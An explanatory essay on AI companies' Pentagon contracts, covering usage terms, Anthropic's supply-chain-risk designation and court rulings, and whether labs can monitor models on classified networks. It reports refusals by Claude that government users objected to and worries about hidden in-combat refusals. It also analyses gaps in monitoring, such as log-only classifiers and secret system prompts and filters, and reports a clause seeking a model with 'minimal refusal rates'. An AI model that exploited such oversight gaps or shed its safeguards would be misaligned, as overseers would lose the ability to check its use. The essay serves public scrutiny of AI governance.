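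Claude reached the military's classified networks through a partnership with the software contractor Palantir, whose platform stood between Anthropic and its users. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports an official's claim that an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether US forces had used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Anthropic denied this and said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

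The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government. Under an amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI embeds security-cleared engineers with the military to help it install and use the system. They can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations around the world.

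Anthropic also wrote separate contract terms. In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, it announced exceptions to its general usage policy that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as fighting human trafficking and identifying covert influence campaigns.

### Why the companies separated this work

A company can't handle government secrets until the government has approved it. Anthropic was vetted for 18 months before the Pentagon's security agency gave it a Top Secret facility clearance. Cloud services need their own certificates. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, have cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. They are ChatGPT Mil, Google's Gemini for Government,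 and a version of Grok from Starshield AI. Classified data requires Level 6 or 7.

These rules protect the government's data, but they don't address the conflict of interest a company faces when it judges whether its own product is safe enough for a large customer.

The contracts add to that conflict. In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. According to The Intercept, all four companies agreed to brief officials on their models, advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy and forecast the risks of future models. In return, they could receive briefings on the military's missions and plans. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Procurement lawyers would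 call this kind of conflict impaired objectivity.

A separate government product can also be less capable than the commercial one, even when it permits more uses. One official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil didn't allow users to build agents or connect a model to their email.

### What the Pentagon contracts allow

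The table compares the four companies. The Google and xAI rows are based on press reports, and the Anthropic row describes the company's position before the Pentagon began to remove Claude.

| Company | Where the model runs | Terms of use | Who may change the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GenAI.mil, and classified networks through the cloud only | "All lawful purposes", with limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI, by its own account |
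| Google | GenAI.mil and classified networks | Any lawful purpose, with a statement that some uses are not intended | Google, which must help adjust them at the government's request |
| xAI | GenAI.mil and classified networks | All lawful use, at any classification level | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Classified networks, through Palantir | A Pentagon usage policy that bans mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, but it can't alter a model already in place |

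OpenAI published part of its contract on 28 February 2026 and added to it on 2 March. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI said it retains "full discretion" over its "safety stack", the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. It also said it would not supply models with "guardrails off" or put its models on devices such as drones.

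OpenAI's full discretion over its safeguards allows it to loosen them. Earlier that month, Axios had reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement, since a model can have weaker safeguards than the public version and still have some. But OpenAI's control over the safeguards is not evidence that they match those on the public version.

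OpenAI's red line on weapons is also stricter than the contract clause meant to secure it. The red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The clause provides only that the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The clause therefore depends mostly on the Pentagon's own policy, chiefly a directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the Pentagon can rewrite.

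OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits. The published language only partly supports this. The requirement to test autonomous systems cites the directive by its date, January 2023, but the clause on human control mentions law, regulation and policy with no date. An unpublished part of the contract may tie that clause to today's rules as well.

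Keeping the model in the cloud is probably a better protection. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) notes that cloud networks can also run automated decision-making, though they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. The restriction therefore makes it hard to use ChatGPT in a drone that has lost its connection, but it wouldn't by itself stop a model in a data centre from choosing targets for a connected drone.

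The March addition bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. Because the ban covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, it leaves open what happens to data about Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. Warren asked the Pentagon whether its AI contracts allow this.

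A dispute about another draft shows how little outsiders can verify. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reported that the released documents included a clause calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the wording, which isn't in the final contract. But the lawsuit had asked only for final contracts, and the document wasn't marked as a draft. The government's lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI may well be right, but neither party has published the full contract, which would settle the matter.

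### Google's and xAI's terms

Google signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, which relays that reporting, the Pentagon may use Gemini for all lawful purposes, and Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote publicly that Google had accepted that it "can't veto usage".

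The agreement does mention the two uses that worry critics. According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Google's technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and "should not be used for" them. Experts told Nolan that this wording imposes no enforceable obligation. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, thought Google would have to remove any safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He saw no such duty in OpenAI's terms, but warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other parts could undermine its assurances.

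xAI appears to have agreed first and with the fewest reservations. In February, a senior official told Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* that one company had accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level, and another source identified it as xAI.

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced a wider set of classified agreements. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that they were for "lawful operational use". Warren's letter lists eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the start-up Reflection. She asked for the full terms by 20 July and asked whether they were identical for all eight. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network contracts. None of the xAI or Google documents released by then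 contained a section on oversight. OpenAI's did, but the government had blacked out the whole section.

### How Anthropic lost its contracts

Anthropic had already loosened its usage policy for the Pentagon. By January 2026, the Pentagon's version allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. That version had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

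In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so a concession to Anthropic would have been an exception to a general rule.

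Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products might endanger national security, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

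According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon offered terms that week that included some of Anthropic's own language on surveillance and autonomy. Anthropic thought the terms still let the department set the limits aside when it thought necessary. Amodei rejected them on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI reached its own classified agreement within hours.

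Anthropic gave a different reason for each exception in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. It thought that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. More reliable models could eventually remove the objection to weapons, but not the one to surveillance.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. In April, an appeals court attributed it to Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses by contract (order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude*, 2026). The courts have since split over whether the Pentagon's actions were legal. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals case was still open in November 2026,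 after Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing.

### Who should set the limits?

The government argues that voters can remove a president but not a software supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, said in an institute statement that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but can't reasonably expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

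One official also objected on practical grounds, telling Axios that the boundaries of Anthropic's two exceptions were unclear. The official said the military couldn't negotiate individual uses with a supplier or risk having Claude unexpectedly block one, but admitted that Claude would be hard to replace quickly. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

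Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help move the military to another supplier. Anthropic also said that, to its knowledge, its exceptions had never affected a government mission. Refusing to sell a product for a certain use is different from vetoing an operation, and a customer who dislikes the terms can usually switch to another supplier. But Thayer's point about embedded suppliers has some force, because a supplier that takes months to replace has some of the power of a veto, even if it never uses it. More than six months after the designation, the Pentagon was still moving the last of its classified work off Claude.

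The disagreement is about whether the law already prohibits the dangerous uses. If it does, a contract that allows "all lawful uses" excludes them, and Anthropic's exceptions add little. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Agencies can buy data about Americans from commercial brokers, and legal experts told Nolan that feeding such data to an AI system could amount to mass surveillance and still be legal.

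Suppose an agency buys a year of location records for a million phones. If an analyst needs an hour to work out each owner's home, job and habits, the whole set would take about 500 years of full-time work, so the agency could examine only a few people. With a model that can do the same work in a few days, the agency could examine everyone without any change in the law.

This is a good argument that the law has a gap, but it doesn't show that companies should fill it. Congress could pass a statute that would bind every supplier, including those that would agree to any contract terms. In April, though, Axios reported that Congress was far from passing such limits. Until it does, a contract may be the only limit on some uses. The Pentagon will sometimes accept such a limit, as it did with OpenAI's ban on using bought data to monitor Americans.

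Google's protesting staff made a related argument. In 2018, thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026, close to 600 signed an open letter when news of the classified deal leaked. A DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously said the number later grew to about a thousand. The researcher objected that Google was supplying general-purpose models that nobody had trained or evaluated for such uses, and that the law didn't cover the risks, and also feared that the contract would set a precedent for more capable systems.

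This time, Google kept the contract. The researcher said many staff didn't know about it because Google had never clearly told them. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, said Google had since closed many of the internal mailing lists that employees could use to organise. So employees' silence is poor evidence that they approve. Secrecy also weakens a check on the company's promises, since the people who build a model can't object to a use they haven't heard of.

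Court records list a brief supporting Anthropic from some OpenAI and Google employees, who were acting in a personal capacity.

### Three meanings of "the same policy"

A company that claims to have one policy for all its customers could mean that the same text applies to everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly don't meet this standard. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* says its central prohibitions apply to "all users and use cases", and one of them forbids customers from operating software for weapons, including for targeting. Yet the Wall Street Journal reported in March, according to The Intercept, that US Central Command had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". A commercial customer who did that would presumably break the policy.

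A company can also keep a single policy by loosening it for everyone. When Google set up its government subsidiary in 2022, Kurian promised that it would follow Google's existing principles. Those principles then included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, which Google removed in February 2025. The subsidiary may still follow the same principles as its parent, but they now rule out less. OpenAI had a general ban on military use until 2024. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the Pentagon agreement, he described the company's principle on weapons as "human responsibility for the use of force". Bloomberg noted that this is close to existing Pentagon policy and less strict than Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons. In September, though, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that the company still refuses any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

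A more realistic standard is one principle with stated exceptions, and Anthropic comes closest to meeting it. Its published policy allows contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges that the restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms. Readers can learn from the policy that some governments have different rules and what test Anthropic applies, but not which agencies have exceptions or what each exception allows. Anthropic also earns fees from the contracts it judges. OpenAI's unpublished exceptions have the same weakness.

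For people outside the company, the most important question is whether a request that fails on the commercial service also fails on a classified network. This depends less on the policy's wording than on the safeguards and who controls them. Anthropic's two bans seemed firm as written, but they were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. OpenAI's published limits on weapons are looser, but they might hold better if OpenAI really does run its own classifiers on the classified network. Google's limits, as reported, are the weakest in practice, because a filter adds little to the law if the government can have it changed whenever it blocks a lawful use.

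### Do safety frameworks cover classified work?

None of the contract terms described above mentions a safety framework, although these frameworks depend on a model's capabilities and not on the customer, and so might be expected to cover government work too. OpenAI promised the Pentagon a safety stack and safety-trained models without referring to its Preparedness Framework. The government clause in Anthropic's usage policy requires adequate "applicable safeguards" but doesn't tie them to a framework. Google's reported duty to adjust its settings has no stated exception for safeguards that a framework requires, and xAI's terms on safeguards are undisclosed. These documents don't establish that any of the four frameworks covers government variants or classified deployments.

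A framework that refers only to "models" or "deployment" would not settle whether a variant of a commercial model counts as a new model that needs its own tests or inherits the commercial model's results. It would also leave unclear whether delivery to a classified network counts as a release that requires all the safeguards of a public release.

A company's safety framework can conflict with its military contracts over cybersecurity. Suppose the framework requires the company to block requests for help with serious cyberattacks once a model becomes good enough at them. A military customer may want that help, and the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's policy permitted offensive cyber operations. If the company keeps the safeguard, the model will refuse work that the contract allows. If it removes the safeguard, it needs an exception to the framework, which the public can't judge unless the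 company discloses it.

Anthropic's commercial safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's monitor only records a risk score for each prompt and can't intervene, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If a framework required real-time blocking, Anthropic would have to give Claude Gov a different monitor or explicitly exempt it.

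## Can a lab oversee work it is not allowed to see?

Claude Gov's monitor gives every prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores, which stay with the Pentagon along with the prompts. If somebody used the model for mass surveillance of Americans, which Anthropic's terms forbade, the company might never find out.

To keep a promise about a model after delivering it, a company needs:

- Usage records, to know what people ask the model to do.
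- Incident reports, to hear when something has gone wrong.
- The power to update or withdraw the model.
- People who may read the evidence and have the authority to act on it.

A gap in one of these can make the others useless. A company has no reason to withdraw its model if it never hears about a breach, and a complete log doesn't help if nobody at the company is allowed to read it.

### What Anthropic told the courts

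In April 2026, the judges hearing Anthropic's appeal asked both sides to explain how Claude works once the Pentagon has deployed it. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that on a classified network, the company can't access the model or see how people use it, and has no technical means of disabling or changing it. The company also can't operate or read the classifiers that monitor the model there. It can influence Claude's behaviour only before deployment.

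Anthropic can't quickly repair a Claude model that the Pentagon is using. A deployed Claude is static, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, so Anthropic has to train a replacement instead of patching it like ordinary software. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run their own tests, which Anthropic doesn't supervise, and the Pentagon decides whether to use the new model. If Anthropic finds a flaw in the commercial version of Claude, it can offer the Pentagon a repaired model, but it can't install that model and won't know how often military users have already run into the flaw.

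Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argued that Anthropic could still affect a model after delivery, and his side pointed to the company's engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that they would get access only from the Pentagon and would work under its direction and supervision. This is a good answer to an accusation of sabotage, but it also means that the engineers aren't independent inspectors, since the Pentagon decides what they see.

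Two months earlier, people familiar with the dispute had disagreed about how much Anthropic could see. One source told Axios they doubted the company's claim that it had enough visibility into Pentagon operations to be comfortable with every use of Claude. Another said Anthropic did have visibility and was confident that users followed its policies.

The April account is more reliable because the head of Anthropic's public sector business gave it in a declaration that the government didn't rebut in the California case, while the February sources were anonymous. But each version suited Anthropic when it came out. In February, the company was arguing that its usage policy worked as a safeguard, and in April it was denying that it could interfere with military operations. The two accounts may also be compatible. The declaration denies only "direct visibility", so Anthropic could still have learnt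 something from Palantir or the Pentagon. If an Anthropic executive did ask Palantir about the Maduro operation, as an official claimed, that would be consistent with Anthropic having no records of its own.

Anthropic's lack of records also limits what it can say about its red lines. It said that, to its knowledge, they had never affected a government mission. This is believable, because the Pentagon would have complained if they had. But the Pentagon would have had no similar reason to tell Anthropic about a use that crossed the red lines.

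Anthropic's power to withdraw the model was weak in law as well as in practice. When Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, he ordered the company to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. President Trump threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during the phase-out. A company that tried to withdraw its model immediately after discovering a breach might face the same threats.

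### What OpenAI offers instead

OpenAI claims to have solved much of this problem. It says it will be able to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, because the service is cloud-only, OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and cleared staff are "in the loop". It also criticised other labs for relying mainly on usage policies, and Anthropic's filings support that criticism.

| What oversight needs | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service, by its own account |
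|---|---|---|
| Usage records | The Pentagon holds the prompts and risk scores | OpenAI runs classifiers, but hasn't said what they record or who keeps the results |
| Incident reports | Feedback that the Pentagon chooses to give | Whatever the classifiers and cleared staff pick up |
| Power to update or withdraw | Anthropic can offer a new model, but can't change or stop the old one | OpenAI can update the classifiers, and can end the contract if the government breaks it |
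| People who may read the evidence | Cleared engineers, if the Pentagon lets them in | Cleared engineers and safety researchers, with undisclosed access |

If the design works as OpenAI describes, it is clearly better for oversight than a contract alone, because a classifier that the company runs can catch some of the misuse the contract forbids.

"Independently verify" is still too strong, because whether a use crosses the red lines depends on facts that never appear in a prompt. Suppose a user asks the model to rank ten buildings by military value. The request looks the same whether an officer will study the list or a program will send it straight to a weapon. A file of location records may not show whose phones they came from, or whether an agency collected Americans' data on purpose. A cleared researcher could ask about these facts, but would have to rely on the customer's answer.

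A lab could also get more alarms than its cleared staff can read. Suppose military users send a million requests a day and ten of those requests cross a red line. A classifier that catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would raise about 1,009 alarms a day, nine of them real. Reading them at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day, or the full-time work of ten or eleven people with clearances. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the number of cleared researchers matters, and OpenAI's statement doesn't give that number.

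Outsiders can confirm very little of this. OpenAI's published contract language covers what the Pentagon may do with the system, but doesn't give OpenAI a right to see logs, keep researchers in place or change a classifier without the Pentagon's permission. Such terms may be in the section on oversight, which the government blacked out before releasing the contract. In its later principles for national security work, OpenAI concedes that its visibility may be limited in highly sensitive settings, which is hard to reconcile with independent verification. The company also expects to join a Pentagon working group with other labs and cloud providers, but describes it as a forum for dialogue.

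Ending the contract is a real penalty, but OpenAI would first have to learn of a violation. It would also have to be willing to cut off the Pentagon's service, which the Pentagon had accused Anthropic of planning to do.

### When control counts as a threat

The government's first argument against Anthropic concerned the company's control over Claude. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a court declaration on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the model or shut it off before or during an operation.

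Anthropic then produced evidence that it couldn't do either. In the next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers eventually told the California court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern", which was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, secretly altered to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgments. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that by the oral argument in May, the worry was about "red line" restrictions inside the software that the government didn't know about.

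Anthropic therefore had to defend itself in court by proving that it had no logs, no kill switch and no way to push an update. Each of these facts helped its defence, which would have been weaker if it had good oversight. But each is also a reason to doubt that Anthropic could keep a safety commitment on a classified network.

The Pentagon seems to object to suppliers that might use such powers to enforce limits it has rejected, not to every supplier that has them. Within hours of banning Anthropic, it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which says it runs and updates its own classifiers. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Rita Lin concluded that the only factor unique to Anthropic was "trust".

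The Pentagon has a legitimate worry, because no commander would want to depend on calling a company for an exception to a red line. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the Pentagon would have to make such calls in real time. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in approving operations, and it offered contract language giving up any such role.

Hidden refusals are a fair concern too, since a model that unexpectedly declines a task in combat could get people killed. Testing before deployment should reveal many of them, and Judge Lin noted that the government never explained in its record why the Pentagon's own tests would be inadequate. But no test covers every situation, and one of Axios' sources said the companies themselves don't fully understand how their models will respond in some scenarios.

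### The two rulings of 2026

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute, and they reached opposite conclusions.

On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Section 3252, the law at issue, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She held that the law was aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

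Much of her reasoning was about whether officials believed their own explanation. Michael's four-page memo contained the whole rationale, and he wrote it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government was also discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model, in sensitive work. Officials who feared sabotage would probably not have done either.

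On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. The argument over an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

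The wording of the laws explains part of the split. Section 4713, the law before the appeals court, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to "deny" or disrupt its use. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, analysed the opinion in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. On that reading, the law is about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions are irrelevant.

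But the courts also disagreed about the facts. Judge Lin thought the government was retaliating against speech, while the majority thought it had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The majority also counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic. Judge Lin noted that nothing suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was unhappy with how the company had handled the refusals there.

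In May, Judge Karen Henderson said in court that she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she argued that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a certain source of manipulation once it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Being willing and able to enforce a restriction also makes a safety commitment credible.

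Her reading suggests that OpenAI has a problem too. If one of its classifiers blocked a lawful military request, OpenAI would be declining to allow a use of the system, which seems to fit the majority's definition. Before designating the company, the defence secretary would still have to find that doing so was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the appeals court gave the Pentagon a good deal of deference on such questions, so a lab with enforceable limits now depends partly on the Pentagon's goodwill.

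The ruling also weakens the one kind of control Anthropic still had, the restrictions it trains into its models. These restrictions remain in a model when it runs on a classified network, and they work without logs or live access. The majority counted them as evidence of risk, even though Anthropic had disclosed that it used them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse predicts that the court will grant it, based on three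 major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in the executive's favour. If the full court also reverses this ruling, a lab could keep real control over its models with less legal risk.

### How Microsoft found out about its customer

A supplier can sometimes act on misuse without reading a customer's secrets. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers. In August, the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

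Microsoft opened a new review after the report. It examined its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but not the unit's data, because it had promised its customers privacy. In September, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees that these records supported parts of the reporting, such as the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

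This is encouraging for OpenAI's cloud-only design. Because the work ran on Microsoft's own machines, Microsoft had billing and storage records and could switch services off. These records show how much of a service a customer uses and when, which may be enough to raise a question even if nobody can read the content.

But journalists, not Microsoft's own monitoring, uncovered the problem, with help from sources and leaked documents. On an American classified network, the same kind of leak could be a crime, and a supplier's staff would have fewer documents to leak. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, so Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but may not have ended the surveillance itself. An American company can also cut off a foreign ministry more easily than it can cut off the Pentagon.

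### What a reviewer could learn from withheld evidence

A trusted outsider can also oversee hidden work. For example, a lab might publish a report claiming that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because it monitors them closely. It could leave some examples out of the public version but show them to an independent evaluator.

In several of these examples, the monitoring missed serious misbehaviour. The evaluator still agrees that the risk is low, but only because the models aren't yet capable enough to do much harm. The evaluator also tells the public that the monitoring is weaker than the report suggests.

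Anyone who read only the lab's report would have trusted the monitoring too much. The lab may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, but readers of a safety report can't assume that withheld material resembles the published material.

This kind of review works because the lab owns the examples and can let the reviewer say publicly how they affected its judgement. A lab can't give a reviewer the same access to a classified deployment. The government would have to clear the reviewer and approve the visit, and could restrict what the reviewer published. The public might then get neither the evidence nor a useful account of how it affected the reviewer's judgement.

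### Who sits above the wall?

A bank's risk managers can see both its loans and its trades. An AI lab with a classified business needs someone with similar access, who is senior enough to suspend a deployment and has the security clearance to see the reasons for doing so.

Federal rules for contractors that handle classified information require a few people at the top to hold clearances, including the company's most senior manager, the chair of its board and the officials responsible for security. The board can formally exclude its other directors by certifying that they won't see classified information and aren't in a position to adversely affect the company's work on classified contracts. This protects secrets from directors who don't need them, but it fits badly with a board committee whose job is to stop unsafe deployments, because the government might consider suspending a deployment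 an adverse effect on that work.

The rules thus give security officers access to classified work but don't require it for the head of safety. Anthropic told the appeals court that the Pentagon had granted it personnel clearances as well as a facility clearance, but didn't list who holds the personnel clearances. OpenAI promised cleared safety researchers, but its statement on the agreement doesn't name any executive or director they report to. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the NSA, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in 2024. He would be an obvious person to oversee classified work, but the statement doesn't mention him, and even a director with a clearance would need the government's approval to see a particular programme.

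Suppose a lab's safety committee has five members, and only one is cleared for a certain deployment. A cleared researcher tells that member about a pattern of requests that seems to cross a red line. The member can urge the committee to suspend the service but can't explain why. The other four have to decide whether to give up a large contract on that member's word alone. If the cleared member is also the chief executive, who is responsible for the company's revenue, the committee may never hear about the concern.

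A researcher in that position could also go to the Pentagon's inspector general or to a congressional committee, which can handle classified complaints. But those bodies look for illegality, waste and abuse, so they would have little reason to act if a use of the model was lawful but broke the company's promise to the public.

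## Does a model behave the same way on both sides?

A military analyst and a commercial customer can type the same request and get different answers, even if one policy covers both. They may be using different models, or the same model with different instructions and filters. A lab that has tested only its public version needs to know what differs before it can say its results hold for the government's version.

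### Four sources of difference

Further training changes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. A company takes a finished model and trains it on extra examples, such as intelligence reports with good summaries. Any answer can change as a result, including answers on subjects the new examples never touched. An outsider with both sets of weights could see immediately that they differ, but not how the difference affects the model's answers. An outsider who could only send prompts to both versions would notice a change only by asking about something it affected.

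A company can change how a model behaves without changing its weights by giving it different instructions. Companies put these in a system prompt, a text that comes before each conversation and that users usually don't see. A government system prompt might describe the model's users as vetted analysts with legal authority for their work, and the model may then answer questions that it would refuse from the public. Anyone who had the text could give it to the public model and compare the results. On a classified network, though, the text may be secret, and an operator can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model's name.

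Using different filters also leaves the model unchanged. It may write the same answer in both places, but a filter blocks it in one. A tester can often recognise a block because a fixed message or an error appears instead of a refusal in the model's own words. A tester can't detect a filter that only keeps records, like Claude Gov's monitor, because the answers would be the same whether or not it was running.

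The two sides may also run different versions. A new model has to pass the government's own tests before it reaches a classified network, so military users may be months behind the public. They may be ahead if an agency gets a model the company hasn't released. This is the easiest difference to check when the company publishes version numbers. Otherwise, a tester could ask the model about recent events, or repeat requests that an older version tends to get wrong.

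A government product might combine an older model, extra training, its own system prompt and a weaker filter. If it answered more forbidden requests than the public version, an outsider couldn't tell which of these caused the difference. The company has all the parts, so it could find out by starting with the public model and changing one thing at a time.

### What Anthropic said about Claude Gov

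Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) introduced the models on 6 June, about three months after the Pentagon began using them. The announcement says that the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defence documents, important languages and dialects, and cybersecurity data. In Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), Thiyagu Ramasamy, head of Anthropic's public sector business, said the company had "custom-built" the models using customer feedback.

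Refusing less may be harmless. It is reasonable for a commercial model to treat a page marked "Top Secret" as a leak and decline to summarise it, but a cleared analyst needs that summary. If Anthropic removed only this refusal, Claude Gov would still refuse everything its usage policy forbids.

But training a model to accept classified markings could also make it less careful about the requests that come with them, such as a request to track a list of Americans. The refusal rate would fall whether or not the model became less careful, and the announcement doesn't say which requests Claude Gov now accepts.

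Anthropic also said that the Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. The announcement includes no results, and two models can score differently on the same tests. If the tests were the same, they probably contained no classified material, and Anthropic says Claude Gov behaves differently when handling such material.

It is unclear whether Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI has published separate safety results for a government version. Results for the public ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok would apply to the GenAI.mil versions only if the company had shown that the two behave alike.

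### How narrow training can change a model broadly

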